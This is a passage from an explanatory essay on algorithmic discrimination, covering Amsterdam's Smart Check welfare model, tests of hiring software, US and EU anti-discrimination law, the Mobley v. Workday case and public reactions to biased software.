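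The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for people with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
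| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Most of these measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that staff thought about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. As in the COMPAS dispute, no imperfect model could satisfy every measure when the base rates differ that much. If staff were more inclined to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of that difference would come from prejudice.

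Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Caseworkers were also biased, but they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

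To correct the model, the city changed how much each training example counted. Among applications worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the opposite among the rest. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between the two groups in how often a flag was wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other people.

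The city then used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, but these found problems at nearly the same rate as under caseworkers. In late November the city announced that it was shelving the project.

The excess investigations probably came from a threshold that was too low, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The corrected model had looked balanced on the earlier applications, so the new weights alone do not explain the reversal. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. The pilot was also short, so chance may have contributed.

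Investigators could run the original model on the pilot's applications and have experts check everyone either model flagged. If both models wrongly flagged more Dutch than non-Dutch people, the applicants or the checking had changed. If only the corrected model did, the correction was at least partly responsible.

Reweighting Smart Check's examples almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but this does not prove that the examples caused the gap. The new weights could have offset a bias that came from the inputs or the label. To test whether the examples were a cause, the city would have needed to replace suspect examples with better ones, for instance by having several experts judge the same applications without seeing anything that suggested nationality.

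### Which tests outsiders can run

An investigator's access to a system determines which possible causes they can test. Outsiders can run some tests on their own, but they need the owner's help to change most parts of its training.

| What the investigator changes | What stays the same | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| One detail of an application | The finished system | The ability to submit test applications |
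| The threshold | The scores | Scores and group membership |
| The people whom the model scores | The model | The model, or an owner willing to run it |
| The label | People, inputs and training method | Training records and a better outcome for the same people |
| The training data | Label and training method | Training records and the means to retrain |
| The objective | Label and data | The training process, or control of the working system |

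Even tests with invented applicants are difficult for a system like pymetrics, because it scores applicants on games that somebody has to play. Its models also ignore names, so changing a name would not affect the score. Bommasani and colleagues instead asked pymetrics to run 1,000 past applicants through 495 of its models, and got usable results for 939. Each of those 939 received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

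The same method could help explain the racial gaps. If a model that recommended few of its own Black applicants also recommended few Black people from a common sample, the problem would lie in how it scores people, not in who applied for that job. But only 3.6% of all applicants identified as Black, so a random sample of 939 would include about 34, too few for a reliable answer. To find out whether the choice of employees caused the gap, pymetrics would also have to retrain its models on a different set of employees.

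Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic groupings, before and after the correction. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that Rotterdam, which had agreed to share only its welfare model, accidentally sent journalists the training data as well. The data gave them a much better view of how the model worked.

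Full access does not always lead to a single answer, because causes can interact. Suppose a hiring model has a gap of 10 percentage points. A better label reduces it to 4 points, better data reduce it to 5, and both together reduce it to 3. The label seems to account for 6 points if the investigator changes it first, but for only 2 if the data have already changed. Likewise, the data seem to account for 5 points or for 1. A common solution is to average over the two orders, which attributes 4 points to the label and 3 to the data. The remaining 3 points may come from the objective, the inputs or a difference between the groups that no change to the model would remove.

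## Who answers for each source

People usually blame someone for a harm if that person could have foreseen it and reasonably prevented it. The three sources of discrimination differ on both points.

Developers are well placed to foresee harm from design choices, because they pick the label and the threshold and can test the system before release. Preventing that harm often takes little extra work. For example, the makers of the hospital software that predicted cost could have predicted illness instead, for the same patients, using the same methods.

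When an AI system absorbs prejudice from public data, most of the people who supplied it can't be held responsible. Somebody who clicked on an arrest ad in 2012 had no reason to think that software was learning from the click. Responsibility therefore falls to the company that chose the data. It may be unable to predict which prejudices a model will pick up, but since Reuters reported on Amazon's recruiting tool in 2018, an employer that trains a model on old hiring records can't easily claim it was unaware of the risk.

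An optimal-choice conflict is easy to foresee, since a lender only has to compare the groups' default rates. It is harder to prevent, because narrowing the gap in approval rates may cost money or reduce accuracy, and the lender may have done nothing to cause the difference in default rates. The lender, its other customers or taxpayers still have to pay for narrowing the gap, and if none of them does, the harm falls on the people who are refused loans.

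US courts ask whether a company intended to discriminate and, if it did not, whether it can justify the effects. They do not sort cases by where the discrimination came from.

### Intent and design choices

The US rule against disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, best fits deliberate design choices because it depends on intent. A US employer would break it by using a program that deducted points for being a woman, as the one at St George's did. The employer doesn't need a hostile motive, and the *Manhart* pension case established that accurate group averages do not justify the different treatment. The rule also covers masking, where an employer chooses an innocent-looking input to exclude a group, although intent is then hard to prove.

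Neither carelessness nor knowledge of discriminatory effects is enough to establish intentional discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. He argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because appeals court precedent requires more than awareness of the effects. On that reasoning, a company that discovers its label disadvantages women, and keeps the label because it is profitable, has not committed disparate treatment. Many people would still call the company reckless, so moral blame extends further here than the legal rule.

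The rule is hard to apply to language models. If a model reads that an applicant is disabled and lowers the applicant's score because of it, the decision is based on a protected attribute, but perhaps nobody at the employer or the developer intended that. It is unclear whose intent a court would examine.

### When accuracy is a defence

Disparate impact, the rule against unjustified effects, has to cover nearly everything else, but Barocas and Selbst doubted that it could. Courts and the federal guidelines treat a practice as justified if it predicts how well people will do in the job, and data mining is a search for predictive patterns. Barocas and Selbst wrote that unless workers have a practical way to show that such a pattern is spurious, the Civil Rights Act "would appear to bless its use".

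Suppose an employer trains a model on managers' ratings of past staff, and the model recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Among past staff, 70% of those with high scores had good ratings, compared with 40% of those with low scores. The employer can present this as proof that the scores predict performance. But the figures would look the same if the managers were prejudiced and the model was partly predicting their prejudice. A rejected applicant would need a better measure of performance than the ratings to expose the problem, and the employer may not have one.

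The defence is strongest when the optimal decision conflicts with fairness, because the prediction is then accurate. An employer that uses sex openly cannot defend itself by showing that its averages for men and women are correct. Oddly, an employer may have a defence if its model reaches a similar result through proxies for sex.

Pauline Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, agreed that courts would fail if they applied the existing doctrine mechanically. The doctrine developed around tests meant to measure an ability, so judges learned to ask whether the test measured it and whether the job required it. A data-mined model rests on no theory of ability, and may link someone's social media habits to performance at work without anybody knowing why. Kim wrote that it is "tautological" to ask whether such a model is related to the job, if that only means correlated with it, because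 the developers kept only what was correlated. She would ask what the correlation means and whether it reflects a cause that will still operate when the employer hires someone new.

Kim's solution is a different reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The statute forbids employers to "classify" workers in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. Kim argues that this directly prohibits classification bias, her term for using sorting or scoring schemes that worsen inequality along such lines. An employer would then have to show that data errors, unrepresentative samples or poorly chosen variables were not distorting the model. In the example, it would have to defend the managers' ratings as well as the model's success in predicting them.

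This would work well against absorbed prejudice and careless design, which involve errors that can be found. It would do less when the optimal decision conflicts with fairness, since an employer with good data and a sound model could meet the burden. In that case, a worker's best hope is the last step of a disparate impact case, which is to identify an equally effective practice with less impact. This step looks more promising than it did in 2016 because of evidence that equally accurate models can treat groups differently, but a worker can seldom search for a better model without the employer's records.

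### Federal policy since April 2025

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC, which investigates workers' complaints, then planned to close almost all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by 30 September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Crowell & Moring expects the agency to send these workers a letter allowing them to sue on their own.

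In the June 2026 opinion that declared the federal guidelines unconstitutional, the Office of Legal Counsel also said courts should read the statute narrowly. Under that reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores would count as job-related unless a worker proved otherwise. Workers would have to show, from their first filing onwards, that the particular practice caused the disparity. They would also have to identify an equally effective alternative themselves, whereas the guidelines had required the employer to search for alternatives.

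Under this reading, what Barocas and Selbst worry about would nearly become a rule, because almost any model that predicts something useful to the employer serves a rational purpose, even if it predicts biased ratings. Kim's proposal, by contrast, would make the employer prove more as models become harder to explain.

The opinion does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring note that Title VII and the existing case law still recognise disparate impact, so employers can lose such cases. But rejected applicants now have to bring them without a federal agency, which can demand records and pay for experts. Most of these applicants do not know that software scored them.

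### The vendor and the employer in *Mobley v. Workday*

Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and received no offers. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that laws that apply to employers did not cover it because it was a software vendor. In July 2024, Lin ruled that those laws also cover an employer's agents, and that Workday could be one if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates.

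Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California tested Workday's argument with an imaginary vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer unaware of this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. The court contrasted this vendor with the maker of spreadsheet software. An employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40 has made the decision itself, so the software's maker is not the employer's agent.

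General-purpose chatbots fall between these examples. A chatbot that ranks applicants contributes to the decision in a way that a spreadsheet does not. But its developer may never have agreed to screen applicants, and the employer may have written the instruction that caused the disparity.

Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed because Mobley's allegations made them plausible, a much lower standard than proof. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, an applicant with an average and independent chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700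 chance of 100 rejections in a row. But real applications are not independent, because each employer sees much the same CV, and among millions of applicants some will have such a run by bad luck.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces past bias, which Workday disputes. They also allege that its software relies on proxies. In June 2026, Lin allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled and ill applicants through signs such as gaps in employment, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. She also held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. The Justice Department's opinion concerns Title VII, so it does not cover claims under state law or the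 federal age and disability statutes.

More than 15,000 people have joined the case's age claims. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions on behalf of applicants nationwide, and on 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that employers switch on and configure the disputed features themselves, that two different companies built them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

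That comparison is weak evidence in Workday's favour. People join a case like this because employers turned them down, so they would describe rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software made matters worse. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. But the records the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and their expert gave no opinion on causation.

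Responsibility is hard to assign partly because the employers and the AI vendor each hold different evidence. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the data belongs to the employers. Each employer can see its own applicants but probably not how the AI works. Workday knows how it works but says that employers make the decisions. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

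### Colorado's retreat

Colorado tried to divide responsibility in advance. Its 2024 AI law would have required both the developers of AI systems and the companies using them for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. This negligence standard suits careless design and prejudice absorbed from data better than a test of intent does. It would have applied to a developer that never checked its label, without requiring proof that the developer meant to discriminate.

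The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care. It mainly gives people the right to know when software influences an important decision, to have unfavourable results explained, to correct wrong data and to ask for human review. These rights help someone whose record contains a mistake, but do little for someone rejected by an accurate model, because an explanation of one person's result does not show how the model treats a group.

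### European rules

European Union (EU) law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, neither of which requires intent. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

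Using sex as an input is likely to be direct discrimination. Prejudice absorbed from data usually raises questions of indirect discrimination, as do optimal decisions that conflict with fairness. European law requires an indirectly discriminatory rule to be necessary, which is a stricter test than the rational purpose that the US Justice Department would accept. Suppose postcodes raise a lending model's accuracy from 84% to 85% but lower an ethnic minority's approval rate by 10 percentage points. Using them is rational, but a European court could still find it unnecessary because the lender could have relied on income and repayment history.

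The protection has gaps because EU directives list the attributes they cover. They protect people against discrimination based on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation at work, but not generally when they borrow money or rent a home, although national laws may. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, add that software can also sort people by traits that nobody would think to list. Dutch insurers charged some drivers more if their home address included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. An online shop could raise prices for users of a particular browser if those users tend to care less about price.

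If the trait is a proxy for a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, indirect discrimination law may apply, though a proxy can be hard to spot when it combines, say, a car model, a postcode and a range of birth years. If it isn't a proxy, a law with a closed list of protected characteristics offers no protection, even when the practice mostly affects poor people or relies on a bad prediction. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare closed lists with open ones, such as the list in the European Convention on Human Rights, which ends with "other status". An open list can cover a new category without new legislation, but it makes it harder for companies to know in advance what is illegal.

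The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs affect their own future inputs, as in predictive policing. They must also record their assumptions about what the data measure, which might have led the hospital software's developers to notice that they were treating cost as a measure of illness. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until then, Europeans must rely mostly on discrimination and data protection law, which generally apply after the harm has happened.

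### Using race or sex to correct a disparity

A company that wants to reduce a disparity usually has to know each person's race or sex, and may have to use it in its decisions. US law makes this risky. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex. Yet Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that setting a separate threshold for each group equalises detention rates with the least loss of accuracy, and the same reasoning applies to hiring rates. An employer that equalised hiring rates this way would therefore be using the method that most clearly breaks the law.

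Trying to avoid a disparate impact claim can also create liability, as it did in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and it feared such a claim. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

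Kim argues that *Ricci* still leaves employers free to test a model for bias and change it before they use it. At that stage nobody has sat an exam or earned a promotion, so nobody loses a result they relied on. The legally safest option is to choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models, neither of which uses race as an input. Reweighting training examples by group, as Amsterdam did, is less certain legally, because the developer uses group membership in training even if the finished model doesn't take it as an input.

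The Justice Department's opinion casts doubt on even the safest case. In it, the department objects to rules that push employers to examine the racial outcomes of their policies and then act on them, which is what most efforts to find a fairer model involve. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion can make it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing will have less to explain to the government, but it may not discover a disparity until an applicant sues.

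Barocas and Selbst trace such conflicts to two theories of what discrimination law is for. On the anticlassification theory, the law should stop people from sorting others by race or sex for any purpose. On the antisubordination theory, it should stop practices that keep some groups below others, so sorting people to undo a disadvantage may be legitimate. A company can often correct a careless label or a prejudiced dataset in ways that satisfy both theories. When the optimal decision itself conflicts with fairness, the company may have to choose between the theories, because every model that ignores group membership may produce a similar gap.

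EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process data about ethnic origin, health or religion. The AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who may use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception does not allow them to use the data to make decisions about individuals. A company that set a lower cut-off for women would still have to stay within the EU's narrow allowance for positive action.

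### Less outrage at software

Accountability goes beyond legal rules, because companies also respond to customers, journalists and jurors. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports a series of experiments about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. They reacted this way because they saw less prejudice in an algorithm. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm, instead of an employee, reduced inequality.

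The participants were right that an algorithm has no hostile motive, but a company chose to use it, and the women lost the same jobs either way. If jurors and customers react as the participants did, a company can reduce its legal and commercial risk by automating a decision without making it any fairer. It would also gain less by fixing a biased system than by retraining a biased manager.

Rules that depend on motive would make this worse. The Justice Department now treats disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent, but most discriminatory software involves no such intent. By contrast, a court can apply Colorado's original duty of care and the EU's concept of indirect discrimination without finding that anyone was prejudiced.

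Software can also provoke strong outrage. The Dutch benefits scandal brought down a government, though officials there had also wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Bigman and colleagues' explanation suggests that people react more strongly when they can see human decisions behind a system. British police chiefs restored the lower threshold for their face-matching software even though they knew that it returned far more false matches for Black people at that setting. If a company had to record who chose the label, who saw the test results and who approved the release, a court or newspaper would know whom to question.
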